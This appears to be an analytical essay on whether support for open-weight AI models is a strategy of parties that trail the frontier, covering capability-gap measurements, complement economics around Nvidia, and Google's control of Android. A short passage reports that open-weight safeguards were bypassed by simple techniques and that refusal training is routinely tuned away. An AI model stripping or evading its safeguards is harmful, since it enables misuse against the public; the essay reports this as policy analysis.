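# Open-Weight AI as a Strategy of the Country Behind, and Whether Support Would Survive a Lead

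## What the claim says and who is behind whom

Open-weight AI models are models that anyone may download, run on their own computers and alter. In late 2026 the strongest of them come from Chinese companies. The strongest models of any kind come from American companies, which keep their best work private. Some analysts suspect that companies and governments favour giving models away because they are behind, and would stop if they took the lead. If they are right, this matters for diplomacy as well as business, because a country's current support for open models is a poor guide to what agreements it would sign a few years from now.

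### What a developer gives away

A large language model is an enormous collection of numbers called weights. During training, an algorithm adjusts billions or trillions of them until the model predicts text well, and the weights store much of what the model has learned, as Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* explains. Anyone who has the weights can run and modify the model. OpenAI and Anthropic keep their best models, such as GPT and Claude, closed, meaning that the weights stay on private servers. Outsiders get only hosted access, meaning use over the internet on computers that the owner or a cloud company controls. The developer of an open-weight model posts the weights for anyone to download.

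"Open source" ought to mean more than open weights, though people use the two terms interchangeably. In Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren’t Enough* (2026), the Stanford computer scientist James Landay sets a strict standard, under which the developer should release the code, the tooling and the training data (or an account of the data that outsiders can audit) along with the weights. He calls releasing only the weights "open distribution". A researcher with only the weights can use the model but cannot, for example, study how its training data shaped its cultural assumptions. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that no single definition of open source is generally accepted, and it classes most of the leading models that people call open source as only open-weight.

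The Chinese terms are even less precise. According to The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all*, Chinese has no separate everyday term for open weights, and the official slogan "open source and openness" has at various times covered data sets, cloud computing and chip designs. A Chinese leader can therefore endorse open source without promising to publish any particular model's weights.

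A company can release a closed model's weights at any time, but it cannot take them back, because strangers will already have copies and can pass them on. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) treats this as a defining fact about open-weight releases. A developer that releases the weights loses the ability to watch for misuse, ban users, patch weaknesses or withdraw the model, all of which depend on controlling access. Training a model to refuse harmful requests still has some effect after release, but anyone with the weights can train the refusals away. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that people have already tuned thousands of open-weight text models to remove them.

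A party that turns against openness can withhold only its future models, because published weights cannot be recalled. The models it released while it was behind stay in circulation, including on its rivals' machines, and lose value only as newer ones overtake them.

### Four statements inside one claim

Alex He, a senior fellow at the Canadian research institute CIGI, argues in *Will China Keep Its AI Models Open Source?* that while China is catching up, openness spreads its models abroad, reduces its dependence on Western platforms and wins it support in developing countries. If China reached or approached technological leadership, he writes, "the incentives may shift from diffusion to protection." Others make similar arguments about companies. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) recalls that some industry observers noticed secrecy beginning at about the time models became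 economically useful. *Open Sourcing GPTs* (2025) describes a firm's choice as a trade-off between faster technical progress, which openness encourages, and immediate profit.

The argument runs together four statements, and each could be false while the others are true.

1. (Benefit) Publishing weights helps a trailing party, meaning a company or country whose best models are weaker than a rival's.
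2. (Motive) The trailing party supports open weights because of that benefit.
3. (Reversal) It would withdraw its support once it held a decisive lead, an advantage large and lasting enough that the rival could not expect to close it soon.
4. (Limits) Its willingness to accept release limits would change too. A release limit is a rule that forbids or conditions publishing the weights of models above some level of capability.

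Moonshot AI, the Chinese start-up that makes the Kimi models, illustrates how a trailing developer can benefit from publishing its weights. Three days after unveiling Kimi K3 in July 2026, it stopped taking new subscribers because demand exceeded its computing capacity. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Scientific American that publishing the weights lets such a company use computing capacity that other firms have already built, an attractive option for laboratories short of chips. But a stronger rival can also download the weights and learn from them, so the trailing party's net gain has to be established case by case.

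Motive is harder to establish, since a party can profit from a policy it adopted for other reasons, and people within a company seldom all share the same motive. According to an article in The Strategist, Moonshot's technicians said their research team favoured open release because of what it let them build, while the marketing team wanted the higher revenue of a closed product.

Reversal could come true even if Motive is false, which is the main difficulty in testing the whole argument. A developer that cares only about safety might judge each release by its marginal risk, the danger it adds beyond what already available models make possible. While the developer trails, its releases often add little risk, but once it leads, each release would give the public something new, so it keeps the weights private. Sincere caution and self-interest can therefore both lead a developer to release weights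 when it is behind and withhold them when it is ahead. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, predicted that within a few years everyone would find open-sourcing AI obviously unwise. The timing alone doesn't show whether a company acting on such a view is protecting the public or its revenue.

The safety account does not excuse every trailing developer, however. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) tested an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai that can build working cyberattacks on its own. Simple techniques got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time but failed against safeguarded Claude models. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but the reasoning does not depend on who ran the tests. A model can trail the closed frontier and still add danger, because the stronger closed models come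 with controls.

As for Limits, a company or country can keep its own weights private without a treaty. A leading country that closes its models might refuse all international rules, or it might welcome a rule because it would bind its rival. A reversal on open weights would not by itself show which of these the country would do.

Those who doubt the claim mostly dispute Reversal. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment, thinks the Communist Party gains too much politically from open source to give it up. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, argues that publishing weights does little to weaken a company's competitive position, because a frontier model remains very hard for whoever downloads it to run well and cheaply. If Liang is right, a leader would lose little by staying open. Landay expects open ecosystems to win in the long run.

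Others expect a mixture. Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, has written that the Chinese industry should treat open and closed source as "two legs", and the article in The Strategist likewise predicts continued sharing of many AI resources but less willingness to share the weights of a model of unprecedented power. The newsletter ChinaTalk gave a different reason for doubting that the openness would last: Chinese laboratories could not afford to train expensive models and then give them away. Closure for lack of money could come while the laboratories are still behind, so it would not be evidence for Reversal, even though it would look the same in the record.

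The trigger also varies between versions. Alex He allows that incentives may change if Chinese firms merely narrow the gap further. That is a much lower bar than a decisive lead, and Chinese firms could meet it far sooner.

### Companies, countries and two different races

A company decides whether to publish its weights. A government can praise, fund, license or forbid publication, but it usually owns no frontier model of its own. Companies and governments also compare themselves with different rivals. Amazon trails Anthropic, another American company, so the company version of the claim predicts that Amazon would release weights, as it did with its Ergo model in December 2026. The country version does not predict releases by firms in the leading country. In China the two versions make the same prediction, because Moonshot and DeepSeek trail the American laboratories just as China trails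 the United States. Chinese openness up to now therefore fits both versions equally well.

A party can be behind on the overall frontier, which is the capability of the strongest models at a given time, open or closed, or on the open frontier, which covers only open-weight models. The United States leads the first and China the second. If leading the open frontier were enough to end a party's support for openness, Chinese companies would already have had reason to stop, yet Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model in the world, on November 4, 2026. The claim therefore has to concern the overall frontier to fit the present facts. Washington has conflicting incentives because the United States has an overall lead to protect but is second in open models and has a market to win back there.

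### How large the gaps are

Sebastian Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures in days how far open-weight models trail closed ones. He takes an open model's score on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on a common scale, and finds the first day on which a publicly available closed model had reached that score. On December 3, 2026, the overall leader was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 with 368 points. China's best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 337, a level that an earlier Claude model had reached 93 days before. The best American open-weight model, Ergo, had 323, which put it 177 days behind.

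These numbers grow by one every day until someone publishes a better open model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when its weights came out. Comparing models on their release days removes that drift, and by this measure the gap has not steadily narrowed. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in early 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in 2026. The 93-day figure is China's distance from the United States only if no Chinese company has a stronger closed model.

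The research group Epoch AI averages over a period instead. For each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, its analysts took the best open-weight model and calculated how long it had been since the best model of any kind was "not significantly better" on their own composite index. The gap averaged four months. This test is generous to open models. The analysts recalculated the index many times on resampled data, and counted an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in as few as 5% of the recalculations. When they required its actual estimate to be higher, the gap grew to six months, even though the models and scores were the same.

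Cybersecurity is treated separately because governments worry most about open release there. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026), Alexander Barry placed GLM-5.3 level with the closed models of six to seven months earlier. His figure comes from a version of Epoch's index that uses only cybersecurity tests, including some that the general index leaves out.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had found a somewhat smaller gap that summer for the preceding model, GLM-5.2. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap at four months on 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a program, and at nearly seven months on simulated networks, where a model has to carry out a long attack by itself. One simulation has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. The institute gives the network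 result less weight because it rests on few simulations. In its 2025 tests, the gap had been six to ten months.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged GLM-5.2 similar overall to a closed model from December 2025, but similar in cybersecurity to one from February 2026. GLM-5.2 appeared in June, so on these tests it was further behind in general ability than in cybersecurity. Epoch's figures show the opposite, with a larger lag in cybersecurity, though they cover different months and models.

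Whether developers can see the test in advance matters more than any of this. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on the public ones and eight to ten on the private ones. Epoch's analysts have noticed the same tendency and think it plausible that open-weight developers tune their models more aggressively to public tests. Results can also differ between one evaluator's indexes. Willison (2026) reported in October, in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, that the Kimi model scored 55 on another Artificial Analysis index, second only to Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. Honest measurements can therefore support both a headline that China has nearly caught up and one that it is most of a year behind.

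All of the dated comparisons can include only closed models that people outside the company have been able to test, and the leading laboratories do not always release their best work. The published figures therefore understate the gap between the open frontier and the best model in existence by however long the companies have been holding their strongest models back. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave it only to selected cyber defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Fasano and colleagues estimate that open-weight models reached comparable capabilities about five months later. A comparison restricted to models on general sale would have missed that head start.

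The American lead over China is not necessarily longer by the same amount, because Chinese companies can hold models back too. The comparison between countries depends on which side is holding back more. Neither government can see all of the other's unreleased models, so a country could restrict its weights wrongly believing it had a decisive lead, or have one for months without knowing it.

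## Giving away one product to profit from another

Training a strong model is expensive, so a company that gives one away has to make its money somewhere else. Most accounts of how it might do so go back to *Strategy Letter V*, an essay about ordinary software in which Joel Spolsky (2002) asked why large public companies were paying engineers to write programs that anyone could get for free.

Spolsky's argument rests on complements, products that people usually buy together, such as cars and petrol or computers and operating systems. When one gets cheaper, people buy more of the other. Cheaper flights to Miami, for example, can help hotels there fill more rooms. A company therefore wants the complements of its own product to be as cheap as possible. Spolsky calls the lowest price that can last the commodity price, which competitors reach when they all sell goods that buyers cannot tell apart.

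IBM is the standard case. When Spolsky was writing, it was paying for work on open-source software, including the free operating system Linux. He argued that IBM was becoming a consulting company, and that businesses that buy large software systems also buy help installing and running them, so IBM could sell more of that help if the software cost less. Spolsky wrote that the consulting division was "winning big" but gave no figures, and he put IBM's spending only at "millions", so the case illustrates the reasoning but is weak evidence for it.

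Gwern Branwen's *Laws of Tech* generalizes the idea. A smartphone needs chips, a radio, an operating system and apps, and it is not much use if any one of them is missing. The customer pays one total price, and the firms that supply the different layers compete for shares of it. A firm does best when it faces little competition in its own layer and competition in every other layer drives prices down to cost.

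### An example with a $100 service

Suppose a customer will pay up to $100 for an AI service that requires a model and computing, and the computing costs $30 to provide. A sole seller of computing charges whatever is left of the $100 after the customer pays for the model, while many sellers undercut one another until the price falls to $30.

| Price of the model | Sellers of computing | Customer pays in total | Profit on computing | Customer saves |
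|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | One | $100 | $20 | $0 |
| $50 | Many | $80 | $0 | $20 |
| Free | One | $100 | $70 | $0 |
| Free | Many | $30 | $0 | $70 |

A free model lets a sole seller of computing earn an extra $50 per customer, but a seller with many competitors gains nothing because customers keep the whole saving.

A free model also brings in new customers, which was Spolsky's main point. Someone who would pay only $60 for the service won't buy it while the model costs $50 and the computing costs at least another $30. Once the model is free, a computing seller can serve that person and make a profit of up to $30.

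But somebody has to pay for the training. If a sole seller of computing spends $500 million on a model and gives it away, it breaks even after ten million customers if it makes $50 on each. A seller with only a quarter of the market would not recover that cost until the whole market reached 40 million customers, even if prices stayed at $100, and the other sellers would profit from a model they did not pay for.

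Suppose the computing seller also owns the best model in the world. If nobody else sells computing, it can publish the weights and still charge $100, because everyone who downloads the model must buy computing from it. If many firms sell computing, the owner can keep the model closed, charge $100 for the whole service and keep $70. Publishing the weights would reduce that $70 to zero. A company that leads in models can therefore publish them without losing revenue if it also controls something else that is scarce, but has a strong reason to keep them closed if it does not.

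Stability AI had no such source of profit. According to Branwen, the company paid for the Stable Diffusion image models and published them, then found little demand for its own hosted service. The benefits went to cloud companies, hobbyists and specialised competitors. The investors' money ran out, and the company, which had no lead to protect, did not release its last model of 2024.

### Three motives and whether each depends on being behind

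A company can give a product away to sell a complement, to cut a rival's revenue, or to win users and a reputation. Discussions of open models often treat these motives as one, although they lead to different predictions about what a company will do once it has caught up.

A company that leads its market can also give away one product to sell another. Netscape, an early leader in web browsers, let people use its browser free at home because it hoped to sell server software. According to Spolsky, the telephone company MCI then offered Netscape so much money that Netscape realised it could profit from the browser too. A company with a popular free product may find that it can charge for both products.

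Giving away a product to cut a rival's revenue works best for a company that is weak in that product, since otherwise it would destroy its own sales, though the company may dominate another market. Microsoft already controlled the market for PC operating systems when it made its browser, Internet Explorer, free for businesses as well as home users, which wiped out a good part of Netscape's income. In the 1980s, the computer maker DEC had similarly funded X, a free system for drawing windows on a screen, to stop Sun, which had more expertise in graphics, from making its own system the standard. Competition then moved back towards hardware, where DEC was strong.

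A company may keep giving a product away after beating its rival, even though this motive ought to fade by then. Internet Explorer took about 98% of the market, by the estimate of a lawyer who had represented Netscape, and Spolsky still described it as free in 2002. Microsoft earned its money from Windows and had no need to charge for the browser. But it never published the browser's source code, so this example is evidence only about price.

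Of the reasons to give a product away, winning users and a reputation depends most on the giver's position. An unknown laboratory gains more than a famous one when thousands of developers try its model, because the famous one already has their attention. An established company can also want more users, but this reason weakens as the policy succeeds. In 2000 Wizards of the Coast, the publisher of *Dungeons & Dragons*, let other companies build on its core rules, expecting wider adoption to sell more copies of its expensive rulebook. The game became very popular, and in November 2022 the publisher tried to replace the licence with a more restrictive one. It backed down after other publishers threatened to fight in court. The company attempted this reversal even though its rulebook was still a complement to the free rules.

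Long before it supported Linux, IBM had also tried to regain control of something it had given away. It published the technical details of its first PC so that other firms would make memory cards and other add-ins, but competitors used the same details to copy the PC itself. IBM then designed a new internal connection system, Micro Channel, and patented it so that anyone making compatible equipment would need a licence. This attempt to regain control failed. IBM made it after the open design had succeeded, which fits the reversal claim, but by then the open design was also reducing IBM's sales of the PC itself.

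Companies that release open models also benefit from what outside developers do with them. In *Competing for the Future of AI*, Jamison and Yu (2026) estimate that immediate income, including sales of related services, covers less than half of what openness costs a developer in the short run. They attribute the rest of the return to later models, which improve because the developer learns from its users. Their data cover Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek, OpenAI and Alibaba's Qwen models. The exact share deserves little weight because they had no direct measure of the costs and chose values that reproduced the companies' observed decisions. Still, the estimate suggests that sales of related services alone don't explain why most open developers publish their models.

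### Why Nvidia gives models away

Nvidia fits the complement explanation better than any of those five. It sells the chips used to train most large models, and it has begun to build open models on a large scale. *Nvidia bets on open models to lift GPU usage* (Liang, 2026) reports that the company spent $6 billion to license the technology of the model developer Poolside and hire about 100 of its engineers. Earlier in the year, Nvidia had said it would invest $26 billion over five years, according to the same article. *Nvidia debuts new AI models at GTC Washington* (Martindale, 2026) reports that the company presented the fourth generation of Nemotron, its own family of open models, in Washington in early December.

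Nvidia builds its open Nemotron models for business reasons, not charity, said Bryan Catanzaro, one of the vice-presidents in charge of Nemotron, in Interconnects' *Why Nvidia builds open models with Bryan Catanzaro* (January 2026). "Job number one" is to find out what chips Nvidia should build. The best chip depends on details of how future models will work, such as how precisely they store numbers. Nvidia's customers spend heavily to discover these details and are reluctant to share them, so Nvidia trains models itself. The second job is to help the whole AI market grow, because Nvidia can then sell more computers.

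Only the second job explains why Nvidia publishes the models, since it could learn most of what it needs about chip design by training them in private. Publishing them makes sense if free models increase chip sales. Bill Wong, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, described the plan that way to The Daily Upside, saying that companies that save on software have "more money for hardware."

Nvidia has a further reason to want many different customers. Bao Yilong (鲍奕龙), in *英伟达开源战略升级* ("Nvidia upgrades its open-source strategy"), notes that three direct buyers supplied 54% of its revenue in the quarter to April 26, 2026. Some of them may be distributors or computer makers that resell to others. Several of the largest users of Nvidia's chips are also developing replacements. Amazon says that nearly a million of its own Trainium 2 chips serve Anthropic's Claude. Bao argues that a few big laboratories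 running similar workloads can move them to custom chips fairly easily, whereas thousands of smaller users with different models need general-purpose chips. Nvidia caters to these smaller users with models such as Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, which runs on a single graphics processor, according to International Business Times' *Nvidia Unveils New Open-Source AI Model* (2026). This is a defensive version of cutting a rival's revenue, because the potential rivals are Nvidia's own best customers.

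The weak point, shown in the last row of the table, is that anyone can run a free model on another company's chips. Nvidia warns in *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations*, part of its annual report for the year to January 2026, that open models running on competitors' platforms could reduce demand for its products. Nvidia tunes the models it releases to its own hardware, which, as The Decoder observed, keeps their users within its ecosystem. So far, competition has not brought its prices close to cost. Its gross margin that year, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of what it sold, was 71.1%, compared with the 70% that the sole seller in the example keeps when the model is free.

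Spolsky had a different doubt. He thought hardware companies would struggle to turn software into a commodity, because people find it annoying to switch programs even when the new one is free. Replacing office software is harder than moving a hard drive from one computer to another. Models have the same problem if the free one is noticeably worse. Bao points out that a bank or a manufacturer will not pay for a cluster of computers to run a model that is far behind the closed ones.

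That gives Nvidia a reason to publish better models as it catches up, which is the opposite of the reversal claim. A free model as good as the best closed one would help Nvidia sell more chips than a free model six months behind. Nobody has been able to test whether Nvidia would publish a model that good, since it trails Amazon even among American makers of open-weight models.

Nvidia would also want to limit the damage that open models do to laboratories selling access to closed ones. Those laboratories spend much of their revenue on computing, so a free model that ruined them would take away some of Nvidia's largest buyers. In the year to January 2026, Nvidia also invested $17.5 billion in private companies and funds, including model makers that use its chips. Catanzaro was careful to say that Nvidia was excited about closed models too. Branwen compares the ideal position to that of an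 arms dealer who sells to all sides. The comparison fits Nvidia, which wants enough open models to widen the market but does not want all models to be open.

The reversal claim is therefore much stronger for companies that make their money by selling models than for companies that profit from something else. Branwen finds that firms that earn their money from hardware or advertising, such as Nvidia and Meta with its Llama models, have released a great deal, while firms that sell the use of their models, such as OpenAI, have released less. This pattern does not show whether a company's business or its place in the race explains the difference, because OpenAI was also ahead of Meta in language models for most of that time. Foster (2025), in *Openness in AI and downstream governance*, expects competition for technological leadership to sustain openness, and thinks openness may even expand.

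### Who would collect the profit in a country

In a press release, Nvidia advertises its newest open models as a way to "advance U.S. technology leadership." But it earns the same money from its chips whoever made the model, so what is good for the company can be quite different from what the government wants. In July 2026 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, called Chinese open models such as Kimi "excellent" and said that Americans should embrace them (Quiroz-Gutierrez 2026, *As Washington panics about Chinese AI*). In its annual report, Nvidia warned that American restrictions on supporting Chinese open models would "negatively impact our business" (quoted in Constellation Research, *Nvidia Nemotron*).

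A government does not sell AI services, so its "complement" must be something else that gains value when models are free. This could be computing hardware, where the government's share of the profit is mostly tax. Nvidia's income tax expense for the year was about $21 billion, though not all of it goes to Washington. For Beijing, the equivalent would be Chinese chipmakers' sales.

However, the profit goes to whoever owns the scarce product, and the owner may be a company in the rival country. Shao and Graylin (2026) write in *Has the AI race shifted* that Chinese developers who publish their weights rely on overseas cloud providers to do much of the work of running the models for users. An American cloud company can therefore charge for running a Chinese model on American chips. If computing is the product that earns the profit, Chinese openness has partly benefited the United States.

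The rest of the economy may also profit from the giveaway. In the last row of the table no seller makes a profit, but the customer saves $70. A company would regard that as a failure, but a government can regard it as a success if the customers are its own country's factories, hospitals and small businesses. A leading country would get this benefit too. But foreign customers save just as much, so the policy makes a country richer without necessarily improving its position against a rival.

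Influence abroad is harder to value. If engineers in other countries build on a nation's models, that nation may gain goodwill and a say over technical standards. The government gets this benefit directly, while the developer may get very little of it. This is the same motive as winning users, but at the level of a nation, and it should weaken in the same way once the users are dependent and have no better alternative.

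Nvidia pays to train the models it gives away and also sells the chips, whereas Moonshot pays for its models while the gains go to cloud companies, chipmakers, users and perhaps the Chinese state. A government that wanted those gains to continue would have to compensate the developer with subsidies or contracts, or order it to publish. In Shao and Graylin's view, Chinese openness was "not the result of some grand strategy" and grew out of the way private companies coped with a shortage of chips. Their opinion piece offers no internal evidence, but if they are right, the openness could end when the companies' circumstances change, even if the government would gain from keeping it.

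States also care about relative power, which companies mostly do not. A chip seller loses nothing when its customers' rivals become more capable, and can sell to them too, but a government may see the same sale as a threat. In April 2025 the United States began to require licences for exports to China of Nvidia's H20 chip, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for stock and orders that it no longer expected to use. Washington gave up profit on a product in which it was ahead to keep a rival behind. It later relented in part, and in February 2026 it licensed small sales of a stronger chip, the H200, on terms that include a 25% tariff. Nvidia can stay open while it is ahead because it only has to consider its sales, but a government that is ahead also has to decide how much it values the lead.

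## How Google kept control of Android after giving it away

Google still publishes the source code of Android, the operating system on most of the world's smartphones, and anyone may copy and change it. Yet outside China, a manufacturer that wants to sell Android phones in large numbers has little choice but to accept Google's terms. Google entered the phone market with no share of it, and gained this control without withdrawing any code it had released.

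### A newcomer that feared being shut out

Google earned most of its money from its search engine and expected people to move from desktop computers to phones. The European Commission's *Antitrust* (2018) explains that in 2005 Google bought the company that first developed Android so that people would keep using Google Search on their phones. Apple launched the iPhone in 2007, and Google introduced Android the next year, according to *General Court Partially Annuls European Commission Decision in Google Android* by Cleary Gottlieb, a law firm that represented Google.

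Whoever controlled a phone's software could decide which search engine its owner saw first. Tim Bray, a former Google employee, asked Vic Gundotra, a Google vice-president, why the company was making Android. The course notes *Google and Android Open Source* reproduce the answer as Bray remembered it years later. Gundotra said Apple was heading for a monopoly on internet phones, which would let it set the terms for mobile advertising and take a cut. "Android doesn't have to win, to win," he said, because it only needed enough users to keep that market competitive. Google gave a similar reason in court, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (Second Chamber)* (2026). It said it had made Android open and free in response to what it considered a lock-out by the owners of other operating systems.

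Manufacturers got a modern operating system for free and adopted it quickly. *Appendix A* of an investigation by Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) traces the change with data from a company that counts website visits. In 2009 Nokia's Symbian led the world with 35% of smartphones in use, while Android had 2% in Britain. Android overtook Symbian worldwide in 2012 with 27%, reached 64% in 2015 and has stayed between 69% and 75% since. By 2015 Symbian and BlackBerry each had 1%.

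Apple kept its operating system for its own phones, so a manufacturer that wanted to license one had almost no alternative to Google. According to the Commission, Google had more than 95% of the market for licensable operating systems outside China by 2018.

### What the free code left out

The published code covers the basic features of a phone. It does not include Google's own apps, such as Maps, Gmail and the Play Store, where most people get their other apps. It also leaves out Google Play Services, a closed package of functions that other companies' apps can use to send notifications, find the phone's location, show advertisements or check security.

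Developers use these functions to save work, but an app that relies on them may not run properly on a phone without the package. Google estimated in 2022 that 70% to 80% of the apps in the Play Store used at least one of them, according to the CMA's *Appendix E*. A manufacturer that took only the free code would therefore have had trouble with many apps from other developers, not just Google's own.

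The technological gap between Google's closed functions and the basic open code also grew throughout the years the case covered, 2011 to 2018, and Google did not dispute this in court. Every function that Google added only to the closed package made the free version less attractive by comparison, although nobody lost anything they already had.

Google updates Play Services through the Play Store, and it told the CMA that this brings new features and security fixes to all Android devices quickly and consistently. The same design can both serve users and strengthen Google's hold on manufacturers, so we can't tell from the design alone which purpose mattered more.

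### The contracts

Manufacturers needed Google's permission to install the closed parts, including the Play Store, which accounted for more than 90% of app downloads on Android devices. Phone owners could not lawfully download the store themselves. To offer it, a manufacturer also had to install Google's search app and, from August 2012, its Chrome browser.

The manufacturer also had to sign an anti-fragmentation agreement, promising not to sell any device with a version of Android that Google had not approved (a "fork"), even if the device had no Google apps on it. Separately, Google shared advertising revenue with some large manufacturers and phone networks that promised not to install a rival search engine on any device in an agreed range.

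People are much more likely to use an app if it comes pre-installed. In 2016, Google handled more than 95% of searches on Android devices, but less than 25% on Windows phones, which came with Microsoft's search engine, Bing. Pre-installation may not explain the whole difference, because Windows phone buyers may have liked Microsoft's services more to begin with.

The anti-fragmentation agreements are the most relevant to open models because they undercut the freedom that the open licence gave. Amazon used that freedom to build its own fork, Fire OS, and looked for manufacturers to put it on their devices. Six of the largest refused, telling Amazon they worried that using it would clearly breach their agreements with Google. As a result, Amazon could not find enough companies free to use its fork. Google blamed the failure of Fire OS on other factors, including its lack of the Play Store.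 The General Court, the lower of the two EU courts that heard the case, replied that those factors were not independent of Google's commercial policy either.

Google argued that incompatible forks would harm Android and that pre-installation paid for its development. The Commission rejected both arguments. It said that Google could set technical standards for phones carrying its own apps without banning other phones, and that the Play Store alone brought in billions of dollars a year. In July 2018 it fined Google €4.34 billion.

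In 2022 the General Court overturned the Commission's finding on exclusive revenue-sharing, partly because it found errors in the Commission's test of whether an equally efficient rival could have matched the payments. It upheld the rest and set the fine at €4.125 billion. The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected Google's last appeal on July 2, 2026 (*Google Android*, 2026). The Commission never objected to the free code itself, and it acknowledged in court that Android had increased opportunities for Google's competitors.

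The timing makes Android mixed evidence for the reversal claim. The Commission treated the anti-fragmentation agreements as illegal from 2011 because, in its view, Google became dominant in Android app stores that year. But Google had followed the same practice since Android began, so it sought control before it was ahead. The agreements would have had little force when Android had 2% of a market, because manufacturers could turn them down, but they became hard to refuse once nearly every phone buyer expected the Play Store. Other parts of Google's conduct fit a reversal better. It added Chrome to the bundle in the year Android became the world's largest smartphone system, and the gap between the closed functions and the free code widened as Android's lead grew.

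After the 2018 decision, Google changed its contracts in Europe. It licensed Search and Chrome separately and began charging manufacturers a fee per device for its other apps. It also offered to pay them for putting Search and Chrome in prominent places, much of which it had previously required. The CMA's *Appendix C* covers five manufacturers that together made about three-quarters of the Android smartphones in use in Britain. In 2024, each received at least as much in these payments as it had paid in fees.

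In October 2025, the CMA concluded that Google and Apple both had substantial and entrenched power over mobile platforms. Oliver Bethell, Google's senior director for competition, called the decision disproportionate and argued in *The CMA’s designation of Google’s mobile ecosystem* (2025) that Google's systems had created more choice. He is surely right if the comparison is with a world in which only Apple made good smartphones.

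### Tighter control since 2025

For years outsiders could watch some of Google's work on Android as it happened. According to 9to5Google, the company confirmed in March 2025 that it would move all development to its internal branches, the working copies of the code that only Google and its partners can see. Outsiders still get the code, but with less warning of what will be in it. But in many cases the public branch already lagged far behind the private one, according to Mishaal Rahman, quoted in *Google Moves Android Development to Internal Branches* (2025). Android Authority expected little effect even on most people who build modified versions, since they usually start from finished releases. Google also said it would keep reviewing code from outsiders, according to Android Authority's *Android OS development is going fully private, but Google still wants help* (2025).

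Later that year, Google announced that phones carrying its services would block apps from developers who had not registered their identity with it, even apps from outside the Play Store. It planned to start in four countries in September 2026 and said the aim was to stop malware and fraud. After complaints, it promised experienced users a way around the block. Google enforces the rule through the phones it certifies, without changing Android's free code.

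Regulators have tried to limit Google's control over Android. On July 16, 2026, the European Commission adopted a decision requiring Google to open 11 Android features to competing AI services on the same terms as its own services, including the Gemini assistant.

### What Huawei lost in 2019

In May 2019 the US government put the Chinese manufacturer Huawei on a list of companies that American firms may not supply without a licence. Google stopped providing its apps and services for new Huawei phones, so those sold outside China came without the Play Store, Maps or Play Services. Huawei could still use the open Android code, and the phones it had already sold kept working.

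Huawei replaced Google's services with its own package, Huawei Mobile Services. The resulting phones were still compatible with Android's open code and met Google's technical requirements, but in Britain they have made up no more than 5% of mobile devices in use in any year since 2020. The loss of Google's services does not fully explain this low share, because the US government also cut Huawei off from advanced chips. Huawei's customers in China had much less to lose, because the Play Store does not operate there.

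Huawei introduced its own operating system, HarmonyOS, in August 2019. Early versions for phones ran Android apps and drew on the open Android code, which gave Huawei time to build a replacement. In 2024 it released a version that no longer runs Android apps. The United States gave Huawei a reason to compete when it cut the company off as a customer, and the code Google had already given away made competing easier.

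The US government decided that Google would drop one of its largest partners, a step Google had no obvious commercial reason to take. A company may keep control of an essential service only to protect its revenue, but its government can later use that control against another country.

### How far the comparison with model weights goes

An open-weight model depends less on its publisher than an Android phone depends on Google, because nobody can recall published weights. When Huawei lost access to Google's services, its new phones had to ship without Google's apps. If a Chinese laboratory cut off a foreign ministry, the ministry's current model would still work as before.

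Switching between language models is also easier than switching between phone systems. In a survey of 2,851 British smartphone users for the CMA's *Proposed decision*, 14% of those replacing an Android phone had moved to an iPhone, and 76% had not considered it. People who switch may lose apps and data and have to learn a new system. A business that uses a language model mostly sends it text and gets text back, so it can often swap in another model after some testing. Models also have no close equivalent of the Play Store, where users attract developers and developers attract more users.

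In *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (2026), the law professor Chinmayi Sharma agrees that dependence on Chinese models is still shallow, since a ministry that can retrain on an American model within months is free to switch. She worries that dependence will deepen if customised models, software tools and trained engineers build up around Chinese models faster than users can switch. DeepSeek has released a model in a number format designed for the next generation of Chinese chips, and eight Chinese chipmakers had a later DeepSeek model running on the day it came out this spring. But moving a Chinese model to American chips still takes only days, by Sharma's account. Chinese developers therefore have much less control over their models' users than Google had over Android through Play Services.

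Having a model's weights is less help in making later versions, though, than having Android's code. Programmers can read source code and keep developing it, as Amazon did with Fire OS. Someone with only the weights can adjust a model but cannot build a much stronger successor without the data, computing power and expertise for another large training run. Sharma argues that a country's real dependence is on the next release, which it does not yet have. A model developer could therefore get more leverage from withholding its next version than Google could from withholding Android's.

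Model developers can also keep control by writing conditions into the licence itself. Google let anyone sell modified versions of Android's open code and imposed its restrictions through separate contracts. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 requires large hosting businesses to negotiate a separate agreement with it. A developer could use such an agreement to ask for payment, and Google's history suggests it could also ask for other things, such as a promise not to host a rival's modified version.

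The developer can also keep the services around the model proprietary. Alibaba gives away its Qwen models partly to bring customers to its cloud business. A laboratory could continue publishing its model weights while offering web search, long-term memory and the best tools for agents only on its own servers. Anyone who downloaded the weights would be in much the same position as a manufacturer that has the open Android code but not Play Services. Independent programmers could build substitutes for many of these tools, so the laboratory would have to keep improving its own.

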